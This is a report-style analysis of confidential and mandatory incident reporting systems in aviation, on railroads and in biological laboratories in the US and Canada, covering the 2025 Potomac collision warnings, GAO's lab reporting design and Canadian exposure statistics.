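The courts have treated the two protections as separate. In a case published by Justia, a pilot named Booher had filed a report and argued that the FAA therefore could not suspend his license. The FAA had not used the report against him, and he did not contest that one of his violations was deliberate. A federal appeals court upheld the suspension. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a pilot whose penalty stood because his conduct, though not deliberate, did not count as inadvertent either.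 The firm's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* stresses that even a successful waiver claim leaves the finding of violation in place.

This promise is weaker than Denmark's, but it gives pilots a selfish reason to report. A first officer who suspects that the controller noticed the wrong altitude can file within 10 days and avoid a possible suspension. In the reporting model given earlier, the waiver raises *b*, the benefit of reporting, most when someone else may reveal the event. The waiver offers no benefit for a near miss that broke no rule and that nobody else saw, so the pilot has to care enough about other crews to report it.

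### How many reports arrive

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In August 2025, AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* reported an average of 11,000 a month for that year. By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports in total. Of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 percent, other civilian pilots 16 percent, flight attendants 15 percent, and controllers, who also have their own program, 3 percent.

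NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts since 1976, or about one for every 280 reports. The other reports are useful mainly to researchers who want many accounts of the same kind of mistake.

Changes in these counts are as hard to interpret as changes in laboratories' counts. According to AIN, reports to a separate program for charter operators fell in 2025, and the foundation that published the figures could not tell whether safety had improved or staff were reporting less.

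### Public investigation of accidents

Confidential reporting covers only part of American aviation safety. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the FAA, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board held a hearing at which officials testified, and within a year it adopted its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The report names the airline, the Army battalion and the control tower and describes what each did wrong, but it refers to the pilots and controllers only by their jobs. The board blamed the FAA and the Army in a press release, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

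Publicity of this kind is unlikely to deter many reports, because an airliner crash cannot be hidden. US agencies therefore name the institutions involved in events that would become public anyway, and protect people who report events that only the crew may know about.

Controllers must also report certain events, such as a loss of the required distance between aircraft, by the end of their shift. These reports go to the FAA, and the NTSB can ask for them. Pilots' reports to their airlines are harder for the NTSB to get. The airlines send them, without names, to a national pool of safety data. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask for data from the pool only in connection with a specific airline accident. It also needs the approval of the pool's board both to get the data and to publish them.

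### Whether the system prevents accidents

Airline flying in the United States is much safer than it was in 1976, and ASRS may be part of the reason. But engines, simulators, radar and weather forecasts have also improved. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry an instrument that warns the crew when the ground is too close, which would probably have made similar accidents rarer even without pilots' reports. Because ASRS opened to the whole country at once, there is no group of American pilots without it to compare against.

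Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System do not measure how often anything happens. A pilot who fears a suspension has a strong reason to file, while one who is unconcerned about a mistake has little reason, and one who never noticed it has none. The public database also contains only a selection of reports, which NASA describes as the most engaging and pertinent. If it contains twice as many reports of one hazard as of another, the first hazard may be more common, or it may only be more alarming or more likely to lead to a penalty.

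NASA credits the reports with helping to bring about the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight, the onboard system that warns pilots of a possible collision, and the training that teaches crews to work together. These examples are plausible, since all three deal with problems that pilots' accounts reveal better than radar traces do. But the list comes from an anniversary newsletter about NASA's own program, in which NASA also acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

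### Confidential reporting on the railways

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which the Federal Railroad Administration modeled on ASRS for American railroads, has come closer to being tested. Railroad workers report to an outside body, now NASA, and are protected from discipline. NASA removes identifying details and sends the reports to a team of workers, managers and federal inspectors at the railroad, which looks for causes and proposes corrections. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) covers two freight and two passenger sites. The researchers compared accidents before and after the program began, or when workers used it more and less. At two of the sites, they could also check for a similar change on parts of the railroad without the program.

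| Site | What the researchers counted | Change at the site | Change elsewhere on the railroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments due to human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | −41% | +9% (not significant) |
| 2 | Derailments at damaged switches, per month | −30% | no comparison |
| 3 | Derailments in rail yards, per month | −20% (not significant) | no comparison |
| 4 | Derailments due to human factors, per year | −41% (not significant) | −39% |

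Site 1 provides the best evidence that confidential reporting can prevent accidents. Workers there reported many events related to derailments, and the railroad responded with a camera in the yard, reflective markers that made switch positions easier to see, and a new policy on equipment left on the track. The derailment rate fell from 4.85 to 2.87 per 100,000 cars moved, with no similar fall at the comparison site. However, site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's rate, and an unusually bad record often improves by itself.

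Site 4 shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Derailments due to human factors fell by 41 percent there, the same as at site 1, but they fell almost as much where there was no program (last column). Sites 2 and 3 had no such comparison, so their improvements may also have had other causes.

Site 2 has at least a believable mechanism. When a train runs through a switch that is set the wrong way, it can damage the switch and derail the next train. Interviewees said that crews used to try to repair such switches themselves, sometimes incorrectly, without telling anyone. Once they were protected from discipline, they told their managers, who had the switch repaired at once. But the 30 percent is weaker evidence than it appears, because Ranney and colleagues compared months in which workers had reported at least one such event with months in which they had not, and chose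 this definition after interviews at the site.

Site 4 also received more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Ranney and colleagues concluded that some of its workers seemed more interested in protection from punishment than in explaining what had happened. The workers' representatives took no part in carrying out corrections, and by the end of the study the share of workers willing to file a report had fallen from 82 to 62 percent. A high count was therefore a poor guide to whether the program worked. (The evaluation was also not fully independent, since the Federal Railroad Administration paid for it and one of its staff was a co-author.)

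Both freight railroads later left the program. Multer and colleagues studied the larger group that had joined by the early 2020s and found that accident rates were lower at participating railroads in some cases, but not consistently over time. They could not separate the program's effect from that of other safety measures. Only one railroad formally tracked whether its corrections worked. NASA protected senders by holding every report for at least 30 days, so that the railroad could not easily connect it with a particular shift. Processing took up to 90 days, though NASA could send a warning about an urgent hazard within about five days.

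A large railroad has since started another pilot. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examines how the railroad set it up, so it cannot show whether accidents fell. The evidence so far on whether confidential reporting reduces accidents consists of one good result with a comparison site, one failure, and two improvements that are hard to interpret.

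### The warnings before the Washington collision

The collision of January 29, 2025, took place over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport and 278 feet above sea level. The helicopter was flying south along Route 4, a published helicopter route that crossed the path of airplanes landing on runway 33. Before the crash, several reporting systems had received accounts of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The NTSB later collected counts of these reports, some of which may describe the same events.

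| Where people reported | Who could see the reports | Close calls | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines' voluntary programs for pilots | airlines and the national pool | 85 | 2020–2024 |
| FAA's voluntary program for controllers | FAA and the national pool | 26 | 2011–2023 |
| Compulsory reports by controllers | FAA and the national pool | 90 | 2013–2024 |
| ASRS | everyone, without names | 33 | 1988–2024 |
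| Army near-miss reports | the Army | 0 | 2019–2025 |

The ASRS reports described most of what later went wrong. One pilot had swerved to avoid a helicopter about 400 feet above the ground. Another, landing on runway 33, reported that a helicopter crew said they could see the airplane and then appeared to turn directly into its path. A tower supervisor reported a helicopter at 800 feet where the limit was 200. Controllers wrote about the strain of handling helicopters and airplanes at the same time, as one controller was doing on the night of the collision. In April 2024 a pilot asked for better separation between helicopters and airplanes after passing about 300 feet above a helicopter with no warning from the tower.

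Radar recorded far more encounters than people reported. From October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. That is about 26 a year, compared with about one a year in ASRS. Not all of the difference is underreporting. Crews who had each other in sight may have seen nothing to report, and the public database does not hold every report that NASA receives. Other crews never knew about the encounter. A helicopter crew may not find out that their aircraft set off an airliner's collision warning, which helps to explain why there were no reports from the Army.

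### Why nobody acted on them

Controllers at the airport had recognized the danger long before. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and controllers formed a working group that proposed moving or removing the section of Route 4 beside the airport. The FAA did neither, and members of the group recalled that senior managers never told them why. The group then asked the FAA to mark danger areas, or "hotspots", on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because hotspots were for movements on the ground.

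FAA rules called for a yearly review of helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had carried one out around Washington. Such a review could have worked without incident reports. A helicopter at the 200-foot height limit over the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal approach to runway 33, and the gap was smaller farther from the shore. In the 13 months before the collision, about half the helicopter flights on that stretch exceeded the height limit at some point.

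The FAA also had software that searched radar data for risky encounters, and it flagged 874 near Reagan National between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision. They did not normally look up the voluntary reports, which might have changed their minds. The rate at which onboard systems instructed pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision was reassuring, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights near Reagan National against 21.7 nationally. But these systems do not give such instructions close to the ground, where the danger at Reagan National was greatest.

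The number of reports probably made the pattern harder to see. Pilots filed 16,116 reports related to the airport through the airlines' programs between February 2020 and October 2024, and the 85 about helicopters were about 0.5% of them. The volume of reports excuses the analysts more than the managers, because the controllers had already identified the hazard and suggested what to do about it.

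Fear may have led staff to withhold some information, though the evidence is mixed. Controllers told the NTSB that they were comfortable using the FAA's voluntary program, and they filed about 40 reports a year on all subjects. But a former quality specialist at the tower said that most losses of separation went unreported, that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she had faced retaliation for raising concerns. Some staff spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. The promise not to punish people for reporting evidently did not protect those who pressed their managers to act on a report.

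Confidentiality played a smaller part, though it helps explain why outsiders missed the pattern. The Army did not take part in the national data pool, and the jet's operator could not see the FAA's radar analyses. Helicopter operators were largely unaware of how often they set off warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out. But the FAA had access to nearly all of the data, and anyone could have read the ASRS reports. Unlike the warning in 1974, which had not been shared outside one airline, the warning in the years before 2025 reached the FAA, which could have moved the route but did not.

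After the collision, which killed 67 people, the FAA immediately restricted helicopter flights near the airport. On March 11, 2025, the NTSB publicly called for a ban on using that part of Route 4 while airplanes were using runway 33, and three days later the FAA removed the section from its charts. Twelve years of internal warnings had not led to these changes. It is impossible to say how much the deaths and the publicity each contributed to them.

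In two of the 50 recommendations in its final report, the NTSB asks the FAA to define a "close proximity encounter" and publish a database of them, and to tell the crews and operators involved soon after each one. Publishing radar data should not discourage reporting as Denmark's disclosure did, because the data are collected whether or not anyone comes forward.

The FAA does not have to accept the NTSB's recommendations, and it has rejected some. After two midair collisions in 2015, the NTSB asked the FAA to use the collisions as examples in controller training. Three companies that run control towers under contract did so, but the FAA replied in 2022 that it did not intend to.

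## Plans for a confidential reporting system for American laboratories

Members of Congress proposed an aviation-style reporting system for laboratories in 2008, the year Texas A&M agreed to its fine. Senator Richard Burr introduced a bill on June 12, according to NIH's *S. 3127—Select Agent Program and Biosafety Improvement Act of 2008*. Congressional records show that a House bill that year had a section on a "biological laboratory incident reporting system". Neither bill became law. GovInfo's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act*, an index of congressional business, lists new bills in both chambers on February 26, 2009.

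The U.S. Congress' *Select Agent Program and Biosafety Improvement Act of 2009* (2009), a Senate bill by Burr and Edward Kennedy, modeled its reporting system on the one NASA runs for aviation. Under the bill, laboratory staff could voluntarily report incidents to a contractor that did not regulate laboratories. The contractor would look for trends and send out alerts, but it could not order corrections, start enforcement, or publish anything specific to a facility.

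The bill did not include the other half of the aviation arrangement, the FAA's promise to waive penalties. It required the contractor to ensure the "anonymity" of people who reported, as far as the law permitted, but did not specify whether the contractor itself could know who they were. A technician could have reported an incident more safely to the contractor than to the regulator, but would have had no assurance about what would happen if CDC learned of it another way.

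### GAO's design

Three House members asked GAO how to design such a system. One of them, Michael Burgess, had called for no-fault reporting at the Texas A&M hearing. GAO studied reporting in aviation, nuclear power and the hospitals of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), interviewed biosafety specialists, and published its findings in 2010. It did not examine whether laboratories needed a system, partly because a federal task force that HHS co-chaired had already recommended one.

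The first choice was between voluntary and compulsory reporting. GAO concluded that compulsory reporting suits a regulator enforcing rules about serious events, while voluntary reporting of smaller events is better for learning. The select agent program already required reports of incidents involving the most dangerous microbes, so GAO proposed voluntary reporting for other laboratory work. NIH objected that staff might think all reporting had become voluntary, or that a voluntary report met their legal duty to report incidents. GAO replied that other industries use both systems together. NIH's worry is still reasonable where institutions misunderstand the compulsory rule, as Texas A&M said it had.

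GAO wanted the voluntary system to accept hazards and near misses as well as the less serious accidents. In early studies, as many as 80 percent of reported laboratory infections could not be traced to a particular incident, and workers often breathe in a microbe without noticing. If staff wait for an obvious incident before reporting, the first sign of trouble may be an illness. GAO's example is mouth pipetting, in which workers drew liquid into a tube by sucking on one end. This once-common practice was dangerous even though it usually made nobody ill.

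A low threshold can also overwhelm analysts with trivial reports, as GAO acknowledged. The airport near Washington later provided an example, when 85 reports about helicopters were mixed in with more than 16,000 others.

Staff would describe events in their own words, and analysts would classify them afterward. One reason is that people in different occupations disagree about what counts as an error. In one study, nurses classed giving a drug late as a medical error, while pharmacists did not. HHS expected free descriptions to produce unintelligible reports and unreliable statistics. A NASA expert told GAO that rigid forms save analysts time but reduce data quality, because the people who write the questions cannot foresee unfamiliar hazards. The NASA expert's point matters more here, because voluntary reports cannot give reliable accident rates in any format.

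Anyone in the building, including cleaners and guards, could choose to report to the laboratory's own safety office or to an independent outside body. Several biosafety specialists insisted that analysis belonged in the laboratory, where people know the microbes and the equipment. But a supervisor or biosafety officer may not pass a report on, and managers may resist findings that embarrass them. VA hospitals began with both an internal system and one run by NASA, but the VA canceled the NASA system after nearly ten years, so the case for keeping two is not settled.

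GAO preferred confidential to anonymous reports, because analysts often understand an event differently once they have talked to the person involved. It also warned that even the suspicion of a breach of confidentiality can stop people from reporting. After courts forced disclosures from one airline reporting program, four major airlines left it, though they later returned. CDC had also given Congress data from select agent reports, with institutions identified, and some of it reached the press. CDC then began removing identifying details from the forms it sent to Congress and set up a controlled reading room for anyone with a special need to see the reports.

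Finally, a central body such as CDC or NIH would feed lessons back to all laboratories and use the reports to improve the national biosafety guidelines, which had relied heavily on published accounts of infections. It could also look for institutions whose reporting had fallen off. The nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, treats a fall in the number of reports from a plant as a possible problem, because it can mean that managers no longer support reporting.

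Feedback helps only if it leads to the right correction. The VA studied how its hospitals had responded to reported drug errors and found that bedside double checks and better equipment had worked, but training had not.

### Two recommendations that HHS rejected

GAO also recommended changes to the existing select agent reporting that it thought the agencies could make without a new law. It asked them to accept reports of smaller events, to offer limited immunity, and to share data abroad and look for gaps in reporting. HHS rejected the first two recommendations and accepted part of the third.

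HHS answered that it already received about 130 reports a year from the institutions it regulated, which it considered enough to monitor safety without burdening them further. It also had inspections, compulsory training and a staff member assigned to each institution. It added that the law required reports only of actual releases. GAO replied that reports of events below the legal threshold could be voluntary, which would make people more likely to report an event when they were unsure whether it counted.

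GAO had the stronger argument in that exchange. The agriculture department put the number of registered institutions at about 381, so each one filed a report about once every three years on average. If spills and needlesticks are common, so few reports don't offer much to learn from.

HHS said that it had no legal authority to grant immunity and knew of no analysis showing that immunity encouraged reporting. It pointed instead to a hotline, opened in April 2010, on which anyone could raise a concern anonymously. GAO argued that the law already gave HHS enough discretion. Congress had set only maximum fines, so HHS could impose smaller fines on people who had properly reported the event.

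This legal argument is plausible, but a smaller fine would remove only a small part of what institutions fear. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) counted $1,887,000 in select agent fines on 12 organizations by August 2008. More than half of that amount came from Texas A&M. Laboratories had filed 270 reports by the end of that year, so even if every fine had arisen from a report, the average would have been about $7,000 per report.

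A suspension can be far more damaging than a fine, as Texas A&M found when its research stopped for almost eight months. GAO mentioned immunity from such administrative action as a possibility, but its reply to HHS gave details only of a reduced fine. HHS also had a fair point about the evidence, because Denmark had introduced immunity, confidentiality and compulsory reporting together, so its success could not show what immunity achieved alone.

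GAO later marked its recommendations to the two agencies as implemented. It cited workshops, an analysis of past reports and a trial international database of laboratory exposures. None of these lowered the threshold for reporting, and GAO did not mention immunity in its explanation. It also recorded that Congress took no action on the national system.

### How laboratories differ from airlines

GAO warned against copying another industry's system without adapting it. Removing names from a laboratory report may not hide who sent it. A pilot's account of flying at the wrong altitude could come from any of thousands of flights, but a report that identifies a microbe and a procedure may fit only one or two research groups. Biosafety specialists at one university told GAO that colleagues could easily work out who was involved. Agricultural researchers there also feared retaliation from groups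 opposed to their work.

The problem is worst for the most dangerous microbes. Work on Ebola virus requires a BSL-4 laboratory, and few American institutions have one. If analysts leave out the microbe and the procedure, they protect the sender but remove most of what another laboratory could use. They could wait and combine similar reports, as CDC did with the 16 meningococcal infections. Readers didn't need to know the hospitals to learn the lesson about working in a cabinet. But collecting enough cases might take years, which is too long for an urgent warning.

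Laboratories also have no equivalent of the FAA, which can promise to waive penalties because it is the agency that imposes them. No agency oversees every laboratory, and GAO found that nobody knew how many there were. The Congressional Research Service explains that the select agent program covers all BSL-4 laboratories, but only some at BSL-3 and relatively few at BSL-2. At other laboratories, the national biosafety guidelines are mostly voluntary, though a federal grant or contract can require them.

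Most laboratories have no federal license that could be suspended, so the government cannot offer to waive a suspension in return for a report. Where the select agent rules do apply, a promise from CDC alone would not stop a funder from withdrawing a grant.

The funder matters more to a laboratory than to an airline, because a laboratory may depend for funding on the same agency that would read its report. A laboratory that breaches the biosafety guidelines can lose its current federal money and any chance of more. Sending reports to an independent recipient, as in the 2009 bill, would reduce this conflict, provided that the funder could not obtain them.

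Staff also depend on the head of the laboratory, whom doctoral students may need for a salary, a degree and later a reference. One specialist told GAO that academic laboratories expect some students to start work before they have had adequate safety training, and that these students may not feel able to demand it. In a group of five people, the head can often guess who reported a faulty centrifuge, even if the government has promised confidentiality. Staff who may have been infected also need medical help quickly, so they usually have to tell someone at work before they can send a confidential report.

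Much laboratory work is solitary, and its mistakes are hard to detect. Radar or a controller may reveal a pilot's error, and radiation detectors can find contamination in nuclear plants. In a laboratory, the only objective proof of most accidents is that someone falls ill. In the earlier reporting model, *q*, the chance that a hidden event is discovered, is therefore very small. Immunity mainly attracts people who expect to be found out, so it would probably bring in fewer reports from laboratories than from pilots. A short form and visible repairs might encourage more laboratory workers to report than immunity would.

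Nuclear power may be a closer comparison than aviation. It has few sites, each easy to recognize, and GAO describes the plants as "hostages of each other" because one plant's poor safety could damage the whole industry. The industry's safety body keeps each plant's reports from the public but gives individual workers no confidentiality. It can expel a plant, which raises the plant's insurance costs and brings more attention from the regulator. Laboratories' reputations are also linked, as researchers elsewhere complained after Texas A&M, but they have no body of their own with that kind of power.

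These differences make it hard to build a system for every laboratory, but they may matter less for the riskiest work. Ritterson and Casagrande argue that the government and a handful of companies carry out most research on dangerous pathogens, so a few large institutions could make much of the change. But having so few institutions also makes it easier to tell which one a report came from.

### Recommendations without an owner

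The idea returned after the CDC's accidents with flu and anthrax in 2014 and the discovery of old smallpox vials at the NIH. The White House asked for reviews, and the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel made its recommendations that December. A second committee followed in October 2015. In *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, Haines and Gronvall (2023) found that by 2022 the government had carried out 16 of the 33 actions the two groups recommended, dealt inadequately with 11 and ignored six. It had not created a no-blame system for select agent incidents modeled on the one in aviation.

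In 2016, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on biological research that could do harm, recommended a database of incidents and near misses. Ritterson and Casagrande, who had pressed the board to recommend one, report that the White House's January 2017 guidance did not address the proposal.

Their own risk assessment shows why they wanted a reporting system. In their scenarios, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail, but they had to take their rates of human error from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. They suggested that the government spend $5 million a year on biosafety research and tracking, about 0.1 percent of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute.

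They also wanted scientists and biosafety officers to agree on what to report before anyone built the database. They defined a near miss as a situation that needed a response but led to no infection or other consequence. That definition would leave out a mistake that nobody responded to, such as a needle scratch that a technician dismissed.

Haines and Gronvall write that efforts to carry out the recommendations were lost or forgotten over time, probably in part because no agency was responsible for the idea. CDC and the agriculture department had authority only over select agents, so a compulsory or well-protected system for all laboratories needed a law, and the expert panels could only advise. The bills of 2008 and 2009 attached the system to a wider renewal of the select agent program, so it also depended on the larger bill passing.

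HHS, the department best placed to run the system, was unenthusiastic. It told GAO that CDC and NIH should first combine the incident data they already held, then decide whether they needed more. It also asked what other safety measures the same money could buy. GAO cited other industries' experience that the benefits can far outweigh the costs, but it had not compared them for laboratories. Combining the existing data first was sensible and cheaper, but it could not reveal near misses that nobody had reported to either agency.

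### Negligence and the neighbors

A confidential system could protect people who do not deserve it. A laboratory head might ignore broken ventilation for months, report it only after someone falls ill, and then claim immunity, while people living nearby are told nothing.

In *Trust, but Verify* (2025), Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, some of whom work at Texas A&M, try to answer this objection by proposing a just culture for high-risk biological research. They want the government to treat most failures to follow the rules as chances to learn. It would first help the institution find the cause, then impose fines if the institution refused to correct the problem or kept repeating it. It would punish deliberate or reckless conduct immediately. The government would also give advice on request, and institutions that followed the advice would have legal protection.

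The plan includes a national no-blame reporting system, but a report would not protect people in cases of "negligence or deliberate misconduct". That exclusion is broader than in the aviation systems that inspired the plan. Denmark withdraws immunity for gross negligence, and European law withdraws protection for severe disregard of an obvious risk. Ordinary negligence can mean a moment's carelessness with a needle, and such a system needs reports of those mistakes. If people lost protection only for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing, the careless technician could report safely, while the laboratory head with the broken ventilation could still face punishment.

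Snyder and colleagues would also allow anonymous reports if the recipient could verify them. They want to guard against false accusations by people who hope to stop research or ruin a rival's reputation. However, a report is harder to check when nobody knows who sent it.

A laboratory's neighbors would lose little from a confidential system that collects near misses people currently keep to themselves, but they would lose a good deal if the laboratory could report a serious release to it instead of to the regulator. Compulsory reports would therefore have to continue alongside it, as GAO proposed, and so would the duty to warn the public about a dangerous release.

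Even published reports would have told neighbors little about the laboratory closest to them, because the 2009 bill banned facility-specific information. The reports could have described common hazards but not which buildings had them. Snyder and colleagues want the government to publish information about incidents and the changes made afterward. This would help neighbors more but would be hard to do without revealing the institution, and often the people involved.

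Joseph Kanabrocki's suggestion to separate laboratory exposures from thefts and losses might ease this conflict. The same federal form now covers a stolen vial, a needlestick, and a vial that breaks in a BSL-3 room where everyone is wearing suitable protection. Haines and Gronvall give the broken vial as an example of a release that exposes nobody. They note that the published total of 193 releases in 2018 may worry readers who do not know how minor a release can be.

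If regulators treated exposures as occupational accidents, staff could report them without the suspicion that surrounds a missing pathogen. Regulators could then publish more detail about thefts and escapes from a building. This division would be imperfect, because an infected worker can carry a contagious microbe home. Health authorities would need to know about such exposures immediately, whichever reporting form the laboratory used.

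### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has since concentrated on banning dangerous research and punishing those who break the rules. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, aimed at dangerous gain-of-function research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, NIH first responded on May 7, when it stopped accepting grant applications for such work and said it intended to suspend existing funding.

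A government-wide policy, covered in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, followed in July 2026. Salgado (2026), in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes the NIH director as promising "strong enforcement, accountability, and transparency measures". According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, appears to apply to all pathogens, and sends doubtful projects to an independent review board. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new federal life sciences grants for five years, penalties that the 2025 order had already announced.

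The penalties are for forbidden research, not for accidents. But an incident report has to describe the experiment, and laboratories that are unsure whether their work is allowed, as many could be, may not want to draw attention to it. 虎嗅网 quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, as warning that the policy could be either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, who had called for a no-fault reporting system, thought the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease.

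In the reporting model, the policy raises both *R*, the loss from reporting, and *C*, the loss from being found out. For a near miss that is unlikely to be discovered, the rise in *R* matters more, so the policy probably discourages reports about borderline experiments. It should make little difference to laboratories whose work is clearly permitted. The director also promised new "reporting requirements", but these seem to concern risky projects rather than accidents. Agencies had 120 days, until about late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance that could make clear which experiments are banned.

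Since June 2025, NIH has also required institutions under its recombinant DNA rules to post their biosafety committees' minutes online. Previously, institutions had to release minutes only on request. Outsiders no longer need a campaign like the Sunshine Project's to obtain them, and an accident is harder to conceal once it has reached the committee. But the requirement may also lead committees to write vaguer minutes, or researchers to settle small incidents before the committee hears of them. Companies that register voluntarily can still leave, as 17 did when Hammond asked for their minutes.

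NIH's proposed biosafety reform is more likely to bring in reports. The proposal, described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, strengthen biosafety committees, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. It was published on August 19 and is open for comments until October 19. Institutions already have to tell NIH about significant accidents in recombinant DNA work. If the final policy extends that duty to all biohazards, NIH would hear about accidents with unmodified microbes that are not on the select agent list.

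As of December 2026, the United States still appears to have no national confidential reporting system for laboratories. A broader requirement to report incidents to NIH would fill part of the gap, but the reports would go to the agency that funds much of the research.

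## Mandatory reports with published results in Canada and at two American institutions

For a decade, Canada has had a national duty to report laboratory incidents involving most microbes that can make people ill, not just a short list of dangerous ones. The Public Health Agency of Canada collects the reports and publishes totals and causes every year. In the United States, reformers have only proposed such a duty, but a few institutions publish their own incidents under their own names, including the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) in Galveston and the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

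### What Canadian laboratories must report

Canada sorts microbes into four risk groups, from group 1, which poses little or no risk, to group 4, which includes Ebola virus. Most laboratories that work with microbes in group 2 or above need a license, and license holders must report incidents to the agency. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main categories of incident. An exposure incident is one that infected or poisoned someone, or could have. A non-exposure incident is the loss or theft of a microbe, or its accidental possession, production or release. After reporting an exposure, the laboratory sends a follow-up report on the causes and the changes it has made.

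Canada's legal threshold for reporting is low, and Parliament recently reworded it. The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2015) required a license holder with "reason to believe" that an incident had caused disease, or might have, to report it without delay. Since March 26, 2026, the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026) has required a report on "reasonable grounds to suspect" this, and suspicion normally requires less evidence than belief. Texas A&M's defense that it thought only a confirmed illness was reportable would fail under either version.

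Failing to report an exposure is an offense, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Exposure Incident Trends in the Public Health Sector*. The agency is usually more lenient about the exposure itself. Snyder and colleagues, who want American regulators to copy the Canadian approach, quote its policy that it normally achieves compliance "through a cooperative approach". It turns to penalties when cooperation fails, and in some cases it can start with them. The agency's *Notification and Reporting under the HPTA and HPTR* (2017), a guideline for license holders, adds that prosecutors cannot use a report in criminal proceedings against the person who made it, unless the information was false. The Government of Canada's text of the Act also protects a laboratory that accidentally grows a microbe it has no license for, as long as it transfers or disposes of the microbe properly.

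In terms of the reporting model, Canada keeps *R*, what a laboratory loses by reporting, fairly low and penalizes concealment. It also raises *q*, the chance that a hidden incident comes out, by requiring laboratories to keep an internal record of all their incidents, which inspectors compare with the reports the agency received.

### Whether the fall after 2018 was real

From 2016 through 2022 the agency confirmed 361 exposure incidents involving 781 people, 753 of whom did not develop an infection. The laboratories themselves rated 84 percent of the incidents as negligible or minor. The table combines the figures in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* with those from the two annual reports published since. The agency now gives rates per 1,000 licenses, which the table converts to the older unit.

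| Year | Active licenses | Exposure incidents | Incidents per 100 licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 835 | 43 | 5.15 |
| 2017 | 905 | 42 | 4.64 |
| 2018 | 985 | 93 | 9.44 |
| 2019 | 996 | 61 | 6.12 |
| 2020 | 999 | 39 | 3.90 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 44 | 4.28 |
| 2022 | 1,048 | 39 | 3.72 |
| 2023 | 1,057 | 63 | 5.96 |
| 2024 | 1,052 | 71 | 6.75 |

The rate fell by 61 percent from 2018 to 2022 but by only 28 percent from 2016 to 2022, so most of the apparent improvement depends on starting at the 2018 peak. The peak was probably not due to chance. The other six years in that period averaged 45 incidents, and if incidents happen independently, random variation would seldom push a year above 60.

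In March 2018 the agency revised its reporting form, adding questions with examples of "human factors", such as a worker who departs from a procedure or a manager who allows too little time to do a job safely. The share of causes that laboratories attributed to human factors rose from 13 percent in 2017 to 22 percent in 2018, while the share attributed to written procedures fell from 36 to 22 percent. The new form probably explains much of that shift. It does not explain the doubling of incidents well, because people usually see the form only after deciding to report, and the number of incidents fell in 2019.

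The agency says it cannot explain the peak, but suggests that laboratories may have become more aware of their duty to report. Greater awareness does not easily explain why reports then fell, since people do not usually forget a legal duty within a year. In Denmark, where a campaign accompanied the new aviation law, reporting rose and stayed high.

The pandemic explains part of the later fall. In 2020 exposure incidents dropped from 61 to 39 and non-exposure incidents from 63 to 27. Many laboratories closed or sent staff home but kept their licenses, so the rate per license could fall even if each hour of laboratory work was as dangerous as before. The agency cannot correct for this because it has no figures on the size of each laboratory's workforce. But there were 54 fewer incidents in 2022 than in 2018, and 32 of that decrease came by 2019, before the pandemic.

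The fall reversed after 2022. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) counted 63 exposure incidents in 2023, and the 2024 total was higher. The 2024 rate was above that of every year except 2018, but not significantly different from the 2016 to 2023 average. If safer habits had caused the earlier fall, they would have had to disappear just as laboratories returned to normal work.

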